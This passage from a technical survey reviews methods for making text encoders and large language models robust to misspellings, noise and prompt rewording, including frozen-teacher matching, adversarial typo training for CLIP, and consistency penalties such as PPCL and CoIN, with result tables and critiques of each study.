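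The frozen target did better on both counts, probably because training on ImageNet labels preserves only the distinctions between ImageNet classes. TeCoA's loss also ignores vector length, which LLaVA uses. This is good evidence for using a frozen target when one encoder serves many tasks, though it comes from images rather than text.

### From misspelled words to noisy sentences

An early version of the idea for text worked on single words and had no frozen copy. Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, extended FastText, which builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for its runs of three to six letters. FastText learns by predicting which words appear near one another. The new method adds a spelling loss:

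$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{FastText}} + \alpha\,\frac{|T|}{|M|}\,L_{\text{spelling}}$$

T is the text corpus, 4.3 billion words from Wikipedia, and M is a set of 20 million pairs of misspelled and correct words. The fraction stops the larger data set from dominating. The spelling loss raises the dot product between a misspelling's vector and the correct word's vector, and lowers it for randomly chosen other words. Training can change both vectors, and the FastText loss keeps them meaningful.

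To make realistic errors, Edizel and colleagues studied how Facebook search users corrected their queries. They counted which letters people replaced, given up to three preceding letters, and used these frequencies to misspell the vocabulary.

The table gives F1 scores for a part-of-speech tagger that uses the vectors. In the "misspelled" test, every word has an error.

| Word vectors | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, misspelled test | 10% misspelled training, misspelled test |
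|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 94.33 | 30.47 | 65.70 |
| Spelling loss, α = 0.05 | 94.25 | 28.52 | 68.92 |
| Spelling loss, α = 0.99 | 90.91 | 32.57 | 61.36 |

Misspelling a tenth of the tagger's training words raised its score by 35 points, and using vectors designed to ignore misspellings added about three more. Without the misspelled training words, these vectors hardly helped. The spelling loss also made the vectors worse at semantic analogies between clean words, such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to Germany".

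In *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) moved from words to sentences and used a frozen teacher, LASER, an encoder that gives translations of the same sentence similar vectors. The student, RoLASER, is a larger network that starts from RoBERTa and has a different tokenizer. The tokenizers can differ because training compares one vector per sentence, so token boundaries don't have to match.

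The training data consist of 2 million English sentences from the web. The noise includes keyboard typos, common misspellings, slang, abbreviations, missing spaces and "leet" spellings such as "loV3". LASER encodes the clean sentence, RoLASER encodes the noisy one, and the loss is the squared difference between the two vectors. About 28% of the sentences stay unaltered, so RoLASER also learns to reproduce LASER's vectors for clean text. Training took 86 hours on eight GPUs.

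The main test is to retrieve the clean version of each noisy sentence from many candidates. For the artificial noise, the candidates include near copies with a different name, number or cause. The last two rows of the table show searches for English sentences from Reddit using German translations encoded with the original LASER. The table also includes c-RoLASER, a student model that takes characters as input.

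| Search errors (%) | LASER | RoLASER | c-RoLASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, natural noise | 4.06 | 2.34 | 3.80 |
| Artificial keyboard typos | 19.60 | 7.09 | 13.49 |
| Artificial mixture of noise | 13.17 | 1.22 | 15.74 |
| German to corrected Reddit English | 0.83 | 0.73 | 4.37 |
| German to original Reddit English | 6.56 | 4.94 | 9.78 |

The German rows show that RoLASER can replace LASER for English while the stored German vectors stay the same. Keyboard typos remained the hardest kind of noise for RoLASER. On 1,967 sentences from Twitter posts, the error rate fell from 0.10% to 0.05%, a drop of only one error, from two to one. Tweet classifiers improved by 0.3 to 1.3 points, and the score on a standard sentence-similarity test fell slightly, from 69.77 to 69.61.

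On Reddit posts, the character-based student put noisy and clean versions slightly closer together than RoLASER did, with an average cosine distance of 0.05 compared with 0.06. But its clean vectors were farther from LASER's, at 0.13 compared with 0.05 for RoLASER. Nishimwe and colleagues attribute its poor results to this drift. Drift directly explains the errors in the German searches. In the English searches, where the student seems to encode both sides, different sentences may also have moved too close together.

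No run trained the student on clean sentences alone, so part of RoLASER's gain could come from its larger network or RoBERTa's pretraining. There was also no augmentation baseline, such as LASER trained on noisy text with its original translation objective.

### A CLIP text encoder trained on damaging edits

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied the frozen-copy loss to CLIP's text encoder. Their method, LEAF, looks for a damaging typo at every training step:

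$$\min_f \sum_x \; \max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le k} \lVert f(x') - f_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The main models use k = 1, so each caption gets at most one edit.

Trying every possible edit would be too slow. A caption of 60 characters has 121 places for an edit, counting the gaps, and each place accepts any character in the alphabet. LEAF instead tests a fixed number of candidates, ρ:

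1. Choose ρ places in the caption at random.
2. Put a space in each place in turn, encode the resulting captions, and keep the place that moves the vector furthest from the target.
3. Draw ρ characters at random and try each one in that place.
4. Train on the caption whose vector lies furthest from the target.

With ρ = 1, the search has no alternatives to compare, so the edit is random. With ρ = 50, each caption needs 100 extra encodings, which the GPU can process in two large batches because this number is the same for every caption. An existing attack called Charmer tests more places in longer texts, so it is harder to run in batches.

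On a small CLIP model, LEAF with ρ = 50 took 3.2 seconds to find edits for 128 captions, while two versions of Charmer took 15 and 118 seconds. After one epoch of training, accuracy under attack was 59.8% with LEAF and 60.2% with either version of Charmer. The full training covers 80,000 captions 30 times, or 18,750 batches, so LEAF's search alone would take about 17 hours at the small model's speed. Using random edits avoids nearly all of this time.

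*Robustness in Both Domains* also limits which edits LEAF can use. An edit is valid only if it reduces the number of English words in the caption, according to a dictionary. This rules out changing "bear" to "beer", which would train the encoder to give a caption about beer the vector of a caption about a bear.

The main test is zero-shot classification of AG News, which means no classifier is trained on its articles. One picture represents each of the four categories, and the model assigns an article to the category whose picture has the most similar vector. In the attacked version, Charmer looks for the single most damaging edit, without being restricted by the word rule. The table also gives accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, which the model classifies by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a bear".

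| Edits in training | Word rule | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7 | 44.5 | 74.7 |
| One, random | yes | 78.2 | 54.4 | 74.7 |
| One, ρ = 20 | yes | 78.4 | 60.7 | 73.6 |
| One, ρ = 50 | yes | 78.0 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| One, random | no | 78.7 | 57.6 | 74.7 |
| Two, random | no | 79.1 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| One, ρ = 50 | no | 78.2 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Two, ρ = 50 | no | 78.0 | 67.8 | 53.3 |

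With one edit and the word rule, random edits raise accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, a little over half of the 18.7-point gain from the strongest search. Without the rule, the same search raises accuracy under attack by 21.8 points but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points.

Making two random edits per caption, with no rule or search, works almost as well as a search with 20 candidates. It scores 60.2% under attack and 73.5% on ImageNet, compared with 60.7% and 73.6% for the search. More random noise is therefore a reasonable first thing to try for anyone who wants to avoid running the search.

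The random runs with the word rule are also at a slight disadvantage because some of their captions had no typo. LEAF reverts an invalid edit, and with only one candidate, it has no other edit to use.

These results concern an opponent who picks the worst possible edit. Ordinary typos rarely fall in the worst place, so the search's advantage would probably be smaller on normal misspelled text, which the study did not test. Every trained model in the table also uses the frozen-copy loss, so the comparison shows only the value of harder noise. Measuring the value of the frozen-copy loss would require a run that trained CLIP on misspelled captions with its original caption-matching loss.

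The method worked on three sizes of CLIP. With the original image encoders left in place, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 60.1%, from 37.6% to 50.2% and from 35.8% to 47.4%. Clean AG News accuracy fell by at most half a point, and ImageNet accuracy fell by 3.0, 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested image retrieval by using captions to search MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The attack changed one or two characters in a caption to move its vector toward that of an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The table shows how often the right photograph ranked first. The tuned models have robust encoders for both text and images.

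| Right image first (%) | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, original | 49.1 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, tuned | 48.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, original | 58.6 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, tuned | 56.8 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14, original | 60.6 | 47.9 | 37.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14, tuned | 56.0 | 52.3 | 48.7 |

The largest model lost 4.7 points on clean captions, though the changed image encoder may explain some of that loss. For the smallest model, training on random edits raised the two-edit score to 36.3% on average. Random edits again gave more than half of the improvement, but this time the clean score stayed at 49.3%.

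The tuned text encoder also worked inside Stable Diffusion, which generates images from captions, without retraining the generator. When captions contained two damaging edits, the tuned encoder raised a score for how well the image matched the original caption from 23.0 to 25.2. On clean captions, it lowered the score from 31.5 to 31.0.

There may be a way to find damaging edits with less computation. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) computes the gradient of a classifier's loss once and picks the single-character edit whose embedding moves furthest in the direction that raises the loss. The paper adds these real edits to training on damaging changes to the embeddings within a small region around the clean text. Most word-level edits stay within that region, but many letter edits break a token and push the embedding far outside it.

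### Training on clean and noisy pairs

A contrastive loss, like the one used for search queries, can replace the frozen copy. For encoders that already learn from pairs of matching texts, this removes the usual distinction between augmentation and a consistency penalty. Adding a clean text and its misspelled copy as a matching pair is augmentation because it changes the data but not the loss, yet it also trains the encoder to give both texts the same vector.

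*When Is Noise Response Universal?* compares two BERT encoders trained with the same contrastive loss, one of which had half of its matching pairs replaced by pairs of a clean text and its misspelled version. When noise affected 10% of the characters, the encoder trained on misspelled text retained 59% of its clean performance, compared with 52% for the ordinary encoder, but it performed slightly worse on clean text.

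In *Cheap Character Noise for OCR-Robust Multilingual Embeddings*, Michail, Opitz and colleagues (2025) adapted two already trained encoders using 20,000 text pairs and about 20 minutes on one GPU. They randomly altered 5% of the characters in one text of each pair. They then tested whether the encoders could match a German or French sentence to its translation among similar sentences with scanning errors.

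Tuning the M-GTE encoder on pairs of clean and noisy sentences from TED talks raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 83.4% on text scanned from difficult type. But accuracy on clean text also rose, from 90.5% to 93.1%, so more than half of the gain had little to do with noise. A control with news sentences shows the effect of noise more clearly, because both runs paired sentences with their translations and only one included errors. Noise added 0.6 points for M-GTE and 2.3 for a second encoder, M-E5B.

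Training didn't use a frozen copy of the encoder to tie the new vectors to the old ones, so anyone who uses this method would have to encode stored texts again. After training on the TED pairs, M-GTE's average score on clean similarity tests in other languages fell from 78.9 to 77.5, while M-E5B's rose.

Training with random noise transferred better than training with realistic scanning errors. On historical newspapers in Luxembourgish, a language absent from the training pairs, random noise raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.9%, while two kinds of simulated scanning errors gave 84.3% and 82.8%. A follow-up by Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), *A Recipe for Adapting Multilingual Embedders to OCR-Error Robustness and Historical Texts*, reports consistent gains on historical and scanned text and comparable performance on clean modern text.

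Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, combine a contrastive loss with a frozen target. They leave BERT unchanged and train a small network on its sentence vectors. The network's encoder compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 128, and its decoder expands it back to 768. The contrastive loss pulls together the compressed vectors of the clean and altered versions of a sentence. A second loss compares the decoder's output with BERT's vector for the clean sentence, whether the input was clean or altered. Both losses have a weight of 1.

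Each alteration replaces a whole noun, verb, adjective or adverb with a synonym or BERT's mask token, or deletes it. Training alters 70% of these words, which often changes what a sentence means. None of the tests involves typos.

When the test masked 90% of the content words, the new vectors found the original sentence among 3,000 candidates 66% of the time, compared with 16% for the best existing encoder. The figures were 47% and 13% with deleted words, and 90% and 84% with synonyms. At low noise levels, all the encoders did about equally well. Six training runs gave nearly identical results.

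The existing encoders were not trained to keep their sentence vectors stable under these alterations, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method itself. *CDAE* has no augmentation baseline, does not test the effect of removing either loss, and reports no results on a practical task. Its design may also suit typos poorly. If BERT loses the meaning of a misspelled word, a network that receives only BERT's final sentence vector may be unable to recover it.

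### What a small distance guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues prove a limit on how much a change in an encoder's vector can affect a similarity score. Let v be the original vector, v′ the new one and t the vector of a class. Then

$$|\cos(v', t) - \cos(v, t)| \le \frac{2\,\lVert v' - v \rVert}{\max(\lVert v \rVert, \lVert v' \rVert)}$$

They state the result for the same image under two encoders, but it holds for any two vectors, including those of a clean and a misspelled text. Each class's score can move by at most this amount, so the best class's lead over any other can shrink by at most twice that. If the clean vector has length 10 and the best class leads by 0.04, a distance below 0.1 between the two vectors guarantees the same prediction.

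Distances in practice are much larger. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the squared distance between an article's original vector and the tuned encoder's vector for the same article after the most damaging edit Charmer could find. For the smallest of the three models, the average fell from 82.6 before tuning to 41.7 after, or distances of about 9.1 and 6.5. With a lead of 0.04 and a distance of 6.5, the bound would guarantee nothing unless the vectors were about 650 long. This fits the results on AG News, where one edit still lowered the tuned model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.2%.

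In any representation matching, the direction of a shift matters as much as its size. A misspelling that shifts an embedding a short distance across a classifier's boundary changes the prediction, while a long shift alongside the boundary does not. The frozen-copy loss contains no information about the classifier, so training can end up mostly reducing long shifts that were harmless. If only one classifier matters and labels are available, training on that classifier's task is more direct.

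Pulling vectors together can also erase differences between real words. Suppose "cat" and "car" appear equally often as complete texts, and a share p of the inputs that read "cat" are really misspellings of "car", and vice versa. Squared error is lowest when the encoder outputs the average of the targets it receives for each input, so

$$f(\text{cat}) - f(\text{car}) = (1-2p)\,\big(f_0(\text{cat}) - f_0(\text{car})\big)$$

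At p = 0.1 the two words' vectors are 20% closer together than before, and at p = 0.5 they are identical. Context normally prevents this in longer texts, but it can't in a single-word search or a phrase like "a photo of a cat".

Random typos keep p small because most of the 75 possible one-letter substitutions in a three-letter word do not produce another word. A search for damaging edits may raise p sharply, since turning one word into another is an effective way to move a vector. This would explain why ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5% when LEAF searched without the word rule but stayed at 74.7% with random edits. The vectors of ten ImageNet class names also moved closer together as the search became stronger.

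A dictionary rule reduces the problem but misses some words. In LEAF's tests, "grass" still became "grads" and "surf" became "smurf", because the dictionary contained neither "grads" nor "smurf". Abbreviations cause the same difficulty for RoLASER. Nishimwe and colleagues give the example of "smh", which can mean "shaking my head" or "so much hate", so a single input has two targets.

Before replacing an encoder with a tuned one, it helps to check how far the vectors for clean text have moved and whether real words one letter apart are still distinct. Nishimwe and colleagues chose their final model by measuring how far the student's vectors for clean and noisy text were from the teacher's clean vector, then adding the two distances. This detects drift, but a test on short texts with similar spellings would also show whether the encoder now confuses them.

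## Fine-tuning a large language model

A text encoder returns one vector per text, so a penalty can directly compare the vectors for the clean and misspelled copies. A large language model produces a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary for each token in its answer. The penalty has to compare these distributions token by token and combine the results into one number.

### Comparing two generated answers

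If both copies of the prompt have the same correct answer, the model's predictions line up token by token during fine-tuning, as they do in translation. Let p_t and q_t be the distributions for answer token t after the clean and noisy prompts. The penalty can average the JS divergence, the symmetric and bounded relative of KL, over the T answer tokens:

$$D_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

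If the two correct answers differ in length, the penalty can compare the average distributions of the two answers instead:

$$D_{\text{mean}} = \mathrm{JS}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \;\Big\|\; \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} q_t\right)$$

For answers of equal length, D_mean is never larger than D_token, because averaging can remove differences, such as a change in word order, but cannot add them. A typo in the prompt normally doesn't change the correct answer, so D_token can be used and is the better choice.

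Both forms average a local error over the whole answer. Suppose the answer has 20 tokens and a typo changes only one prediction, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.01, 0.99). The JS divergence at that token is 0.499, but the average over the answer is only 0.025. Averaging dilutes the label loss in the same way, but the gradients favor the label loss. The JS gradient is very small when a prediction has flipped this far, so without a label on the noisy copy, JS should correct few serious errors.

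### An ablation on voice commands

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) introduced both forms of the penalty in a method called PPCL, described in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, to interpret requests to a voice assistant. For "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to write out the intent (setting an alarm) and the slots (a time, "five am", and a date, "this week"). The main data set was the English part of MASSIVE, a collection of requests to Amazon's Alexa.

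They changed the requests in three ways: sound-alike errors, synonyms and paraphrases. Sound-alike errors replace words with similar-sounding ones, as in "give mi moore lite" for "give me more lite". The model interpreted this altered request as a question about a contact called "mi moore". PPCL uses D_token for sound-alikes and synonyms, which keep the number of words, and therefore of slot labels, the same. It uses D_mean for paraphrases.

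Training with the full loss is combined training with a JS penalty. Qiang and colleagues also tried stability training, which keeps the penalty but omits the label loss on the altered copy, and plain augmentation, which uses both label losses without the penalty. The sound-alike errors reduced the original model's intent accuracy by 16.7% and its slot F1 by 40.8%. The table shows how much of each drop the training methods recovered, with intents before the slash and slots after it.

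| Share of loss recovered (%) | Sound-alikes | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 5 / 19 | 13 / 19 | 9 / 6 |
| Augmentation, same number of copies | 46 / 55 | 60 / 47 | 31 / 45 |
| Augmentation, about 50,000 copies | 45 / 51 | 71 / 53 | 57 / 74 |
| Both (PPCL) | 47 / 62 | 73 / 85 | 57 / 60 |

The penalty did little by itself, as its weak slope would suggest. Adding the penalty to augmentation with the same altered copies raised the average recovery from 46% to 59% for intents and from 49% to 69% for slots. It also improved all six scores on each of two smaller data sets, ATIS (questions about flights) and SNIPS (commands for a home assistant). This comparison isolates the penalty's effect, and the result is among the most favorable to the penalty in the applications covered so far.

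PPCL used 3,000 to 6,000 altered copies, so the 50,000-copy runs had roughly eight to seventeen times as many. Qiang and colleagues count PPCL as better in five of the six comparisons with the larger runs, but one of the five is a tie. Augmentation with 50,000 copies did clearly better on slots in paraphrased requests. For sound-alikes, the extra copies brought no benefit, so the penalty helped there in a way that more data of the same kind did not.

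Several details make the size of the gain uncertain. The recovery figures are based on the ratio of the score on altered requests to the score on clean ones, so a method can improve them by lowering the clean score, and the ablation doesn't give the clean scores after training. Qiang and colleagues tuned the weights of the three loss terms for each data set and trained for two further epochs with the PPCL loss, but they don't describe the tuning or schedule of the augmentation runs. Some of the drops in score are also small. On SNIPS, which has 700 test requests, sound-alikes reduced the number of correctly classified intents by at most about ten, so recovering 100% of that drop instead of 84% means one or two more correct answers.

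### The same penalty on unseen tasks

PPCL was tested on the same task and kinds of changes it was trained on. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, used a harder test. They trained four models on 48 data sets, covering tasks such as question answering, summarization and sentiment, and tested them on 11 data sets from tasks absent from training. Each data set came with several templates, which are human-written wordings of the same question. They aimed to make the model's answer independent of the template.

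They trained all the weights of the two smaller models. For the two with 8 billion parameters, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They compared PPCL and CoIN with several ways of arranging ordinary training examples in batches. CoIN, a contrastive method from *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), pulls together the hidden vectors of the same example under two templates and pushes apart those of different examples.

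PPCL and CoIN need templates with identical correct answers, so Sadrieh and Štefánik also ran a control that shuffled only those templates. The table gives Rouge-L scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, multiplied by 100. The first number is the average over all templates and the second is the score with the worst template.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
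|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per data set | 51.4 / 30.8 | 47.9 / 21.0 | 63.4 / 41.6 | 63.9 / 51.9 |
| All templates, shuffled | 55.4 / 40.6 | 53.1 / 31.0 | 66.8 / 48.5 | 64.2 / 45.8 |
| Templates with shared answers, shuffled | 54.9 / 41.6 | 53.1 / 31.1 | 66.3 / 47.7 | 63.4 / 47.3 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 55.6 / 45.2 | 52.4 / 37.9 | 65.5 / 46.7 | 64.8 / 46.4 |
| One template per batch | 56.3 / 44.9 | 53.4 / 36.3 | 65.3 / 46.2 | 64.5 / 49.3 |
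| PPCL | 52.1 / 36.8 | 53.1 / 31.6 | 65.9 / 48.0 | 64.9 / 47.0 |
| CoIN | 52.9 / 39.2 | 51.1 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 48.0 | 64.3 / 53.0 |

Training on several templates raised the average on every model, but neither penalty reliably raised it further. Compared with the control on shared-answer templates, PPCL changed the average by −2.8, 0.0, −0.4 and +1.5 points, in the order of the columns, and CoIN by −2.0, −2.0, +1.0 and +0.9. Both penalties did better on Llama3.1-8B than on the small models, but four models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

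There were two notable exceptions. CoIN had the highest average of any method on Qwen3-8B. PPCL scored highest on Llama3.1-8B when the model's answer was taken to be the option it gave the highest probability, reaching 58.7% compared with 56.4% for shuffled templates. The gap between the best and worst template remained at 40 to 57% of performance, so no method came close to removing the problem.

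After training, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the JS divergence between templates, the quantity PPCL penalizes. The table shows this divergence averaged over the answer tokens, for new examples of the trained tasks and for the unseen tasks.

| JS divergence between templates | Llama3.2-1B, trained tasks | Llama3.2-1B, unseen tasks | Llama3.1-8B, trained tasks | Llama3.1-8B, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
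| One template per data set | .047 | .033 | .045 | .038 |
| All templates, shuffled | .015 | .038 | .011 | .030 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | .012 | .036 | .011 | .026 |
| PPCL | .011 | .040 | .010 | .028 |

Varied templates alone cut the divergence on trained tasks to between a third and a quarter of its original value, which left little for the penalty to remove. PPCL lowered it slightly further on both Llama models, but this advantage disappeared on unseen tasks, where PPCL had the highest divergence of all the methods on Llama3.2-1B. On the Qwen models, PPCL did not have the lowest divergence even on trained tasks.

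CoIN failed differently. It separated examples very well at the last token of the answer, where its loss applies, but much less well at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to answer. Because CoIN's negative examples have different answers, the model can lower the loss by encoding the answer in the hidden vector at the end of the answer, without improving how it represents the prompt.

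Insufficient tuning might explain part of these results. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for every model and loss, but tuned PPCL's penalty weight only on the two small models. On Qwen3-0.6B, weights of 0.1 and 1 both gave an average of 50.9, while 10 gave 49.5 and 100 gave 35.3. They copied CoIN's settings from the original work. They also note that they tested one method of each type, no model above 8 billion parameters, and mostly tasks with short answers.

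The choice of penalty may matter too. Their version of PPCL uses D_mean throughout, although D_token would also work because the templates being compared have identical correct answers. The results are therefore evidence against D_mean, the weaker form of the penalty. The original ablation used D_token for both kinds of word replacement.

Sadrieh's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, submitted in July 2026, reports similar experiments with somewhat different training data. PPCL was the best method on Llama3.1-8B by every measure, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. On new examples of the trained tasks, PPCL and CoIN still failed to beat simple batch construction on most models, so the difficulty of the unseen tasks can't be the whole explanation. The thesis favors shuffling all templates, while the later paper favors one template per batch, so the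 ranking of these simple methods is not settled either.

The thesis also changes how training combines gradients, to make answers agree across templates without a penalty. For 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions. Prompt-TIES computes a separate gradient for each template and sets the smallest 20% of its entries to zero. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total gradient and averages only the gradients that point that way. On the two small models, this roughly halved how much the score for a single example varied between templates, though it lowered accuracy on Llama3.2-1B. It had no such advantage on the larger models trained with LoRA. The same method could be applied to clean and misspelled copies of a text, but none of these studies tested it.

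### Tests with character edits

Neither the PPCL ablation nor the comparison by Sadrieh and Štefánik used typos. Some of the sound-alike errors look like misspellings, such as "aul" for "all". On MASSIVE, the penalty added the least to augmentation for sound-alike errors, improving recovery by one point for intents and seven for slots. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov and colleagues, 2025) also evaluated PPCL. Sadrieh and Štefánik describe that study as covering small changes, such as different separators in the prompt, and concentrating on methods that do not change the model's training.

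Yan and colleagues tested CoIN on misspelled instructions. They trained Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA, on 52,000 examples, each with its original instruction and one paraphrase. The training data contained no typos. They then used DeepWordBug, which edits letters in important words, to add misspellings to unseen instructions for ten language-understanding tasks. They also tested replaced words, random strings added to the end of instructions, and new paraphrases.

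CoIN's baseline had the same training data and label loss but no contrastive penalty. CoIN beat it by 2.5 points of accuracy on average and did better on every type of change, including character edits. Agreement learned from paraphrases therefore carried over to typos to some extent. CoIN may have done better here because the ten tasks were part of the training data, unlike the test tasks of Sadrieh and Štefánik. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would still help a model trained on misspelled instructions.

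Yan and colleagues describe CoIN's penalty weight as scaling the contrastive loss up to the size of the label loss, with an upper limit of 1,000. If the label loss is 0.5 and the contrastive loss is 0.01, the weight should be 50. Their printed formula, however, takes the maximum of 1,000 and the ratio of the label loss to the contrastive loss, which would make the weight at least 1,000. A reimplementation would need to take the minimum to match their description.

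Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, report separate figures for character edits. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, changing only the instruction and not the texts to be classified. One altered instruction began "Evaluane the sentiment". They used a search to find the edits that lowered accuracy most, excluding any that changed the class names.

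The representation matching method trains LoRA matrices to reduce the cosine distance between the hidden vectors of a clean and an altered instruction at the model's middle layer. One alternative prompts the model, with a few worked examples, to correct the instruction before using it. Another version first fine-tunes the model to make these corrections, using the same 2,900 pairs of clean and altered text as representation matching, then repeats the correction up to five times.

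| Relative loss of accuracy (%) | Character edits | Word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Representation matching | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Correction by the original model | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Repeated correction by a fine-tuned model | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Representation matching recovered about a third of the loss from either kind of edit. Asking the model to fix the spelling, with no training, recovered almost four fifths of the loss from character edits. In the search experiments too, a good spelling checker helped more than a consistency penalty. A language model has usually been trained on enough misspelled text to correct "Evaluane", and a separate correction step lets it use that ability.

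Correction takes especially little compute here because one instruction serves a whole data set and has to be corrected only once. A chatbot would have to correct every incoming message, which adds a model call each time and might change names or code that the user typed correctly. Training avoids the extra call. Agrawal and colleagues found that representation matching is weaker than correction, but they did not compare it with plain augmentation, which trains on misspelled instructions and correct labels.

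### Agreement without labels

Labels are often missing for the requests that people send to a language model. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, replace them with the model's own majority answer across several phrasings of a question. The method works as follows:

1. Put each question to the model in all available phrasings and record the answers.
2. If more than half of the answers agree, use that answer as the label. Otherwise, skip the question.
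3. Train the model to give this answer to every phrasing, using the ordinary label loss.
4. Select the phrasings that produced the majority answer most confidently and average their predicted distributions. A KL penalty pulls the remaining phrasings toward this average, and a JS penalty keeps the confident ones close together.

If the predictions for all phrasings already agree with enough confidence, only the JS penalty applies in the last step. The first three steps alone amount to augmentation with predicted labels. Hejabi and colleagues compared this baseline with the full method and with swarm distillation, an older method that only moves the predictions for different phrasings closer to one another. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 11 classification data sets. The table shows the average changes from the original model, in percentage points. Agreement is the chance that two randomly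 chosen phrasings of a question receive the same answer.

| Training without labels | F1 | Agreement | Spread of F1 across phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation (penalty only) | +1.40 | −0.38 | −0.47 |
| Majority answer as label | +8.36 | +11.68 | −3.05 |
| Majority answer and penalties | +8.94 | +11.62 | −3.29 |

As in the PPCL ablation, the penalty alone helps little, training on labels gives most of the improvement, and combining the two gives a slightly higher F1. The penalties raised F1 by 0.58 points but did not raise average agreement, which they are meant to increase. Their effect on agreement varied between data sets. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, they raised agreement from 72.4% to 77.0%. On the hardest of three sets of sentence pairs written to cause model errors, they lowered it from 72.4% to 68.7%.

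The direction of the KL penalty may limit its effect. The penalty is KL(q‖p), where q is the distribution for the phrasing that needs correcting, so it only weakly corrects phrasings for which the model confidently gives an answer other than the majority one.

A majority can also be wrong. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its F1 was only 11.5 before training. The full method raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered F1 to 10.0.

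Hejabi and colleagues did not test character edits. A vote is less necessary when typos are added to clean text, because the model's answer to the clean text can serve as the label. Real messages that arrive misspelled have no clean copy, so a vote over several corrected versions might supply the label instead.

### Penalizing the part of the answer that changes

Averaging over a long answer makes a single wrong name or number nearly invisible to the penalty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, address this with a method called S²R², which gives extra weight to the parts of an answer that change most. It splits the answer into segments at punctuation marks and represents each segment by the average of its hidden vectors. It then matches the segments of the clean and noisy copies so that the total cosine distance is as small as possible. The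 distance left for each segment is its drift. For an answer whose segments have drifts d_1 to d_n, the penalty is

$$\bar d + \frac{\ln\left(e^{\beta d_1} + \dots + e^{\beta d_n}\right)}{\beta}$$

The first term is the ordinary average. The second is a smooth version of the maximum, and a larger β brings it closer to the true maximum.

Suppose an answer has five segments and β is 10. If every segment drifts by 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 + 0.26 = 0.36. If four segments stay the same and one drifts by 0.5, the average is still 0.10, but the second term rises to 0.50 and the penalty to 0.60. An average alone would give both cases the same penalty, although the second is more likely to contain a changed fact.

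During training, the clean and misspelled copies use the same reference answer, so their segments already correspond and the matching step may have little effect. The loss also includes the label loss on the answer and a term that keeps the attention LoRA matrices small. The label loss appears to cover only the clean copy, which would make this a form of stability training.

Li and colleagues tested the method on summarizing news and biomedical articles. For their typo test, they swapped letters within words and then deleted some words, so the test doesn't measure misspelling alone. They compared the method with R3F and SMART, two earlier consistency methods. The table shows the relative change in ROUGE-L between clean and damaged articles, where lower is better.

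| Change in ROUGE-L (%) | R3F | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| BART, XSum news | 3.2 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| T5, PubMed abstracts | 12.7 | 5.1 | 32.3 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed abstracts | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.0 |

S²R² had the smallest change in two of the four settings, by narrow margins, and the largest in the other two. With T5, its summaries of clean and damaged articles were much closer in meaning than the other methods' were, according to an automatic similarity score, but the overlap between its summaries and the reference summaries changed by almost a third. Li and colleagues suggest that part of this change reflects valid rewording.

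They also report an average change on CNN/DailyMail that is 81% smaller than SMART's, based on an average of 0.0012 over typos, synonyms and paraphrases. But the three values in their results average 0.0026, which would make the reduction about 60%.

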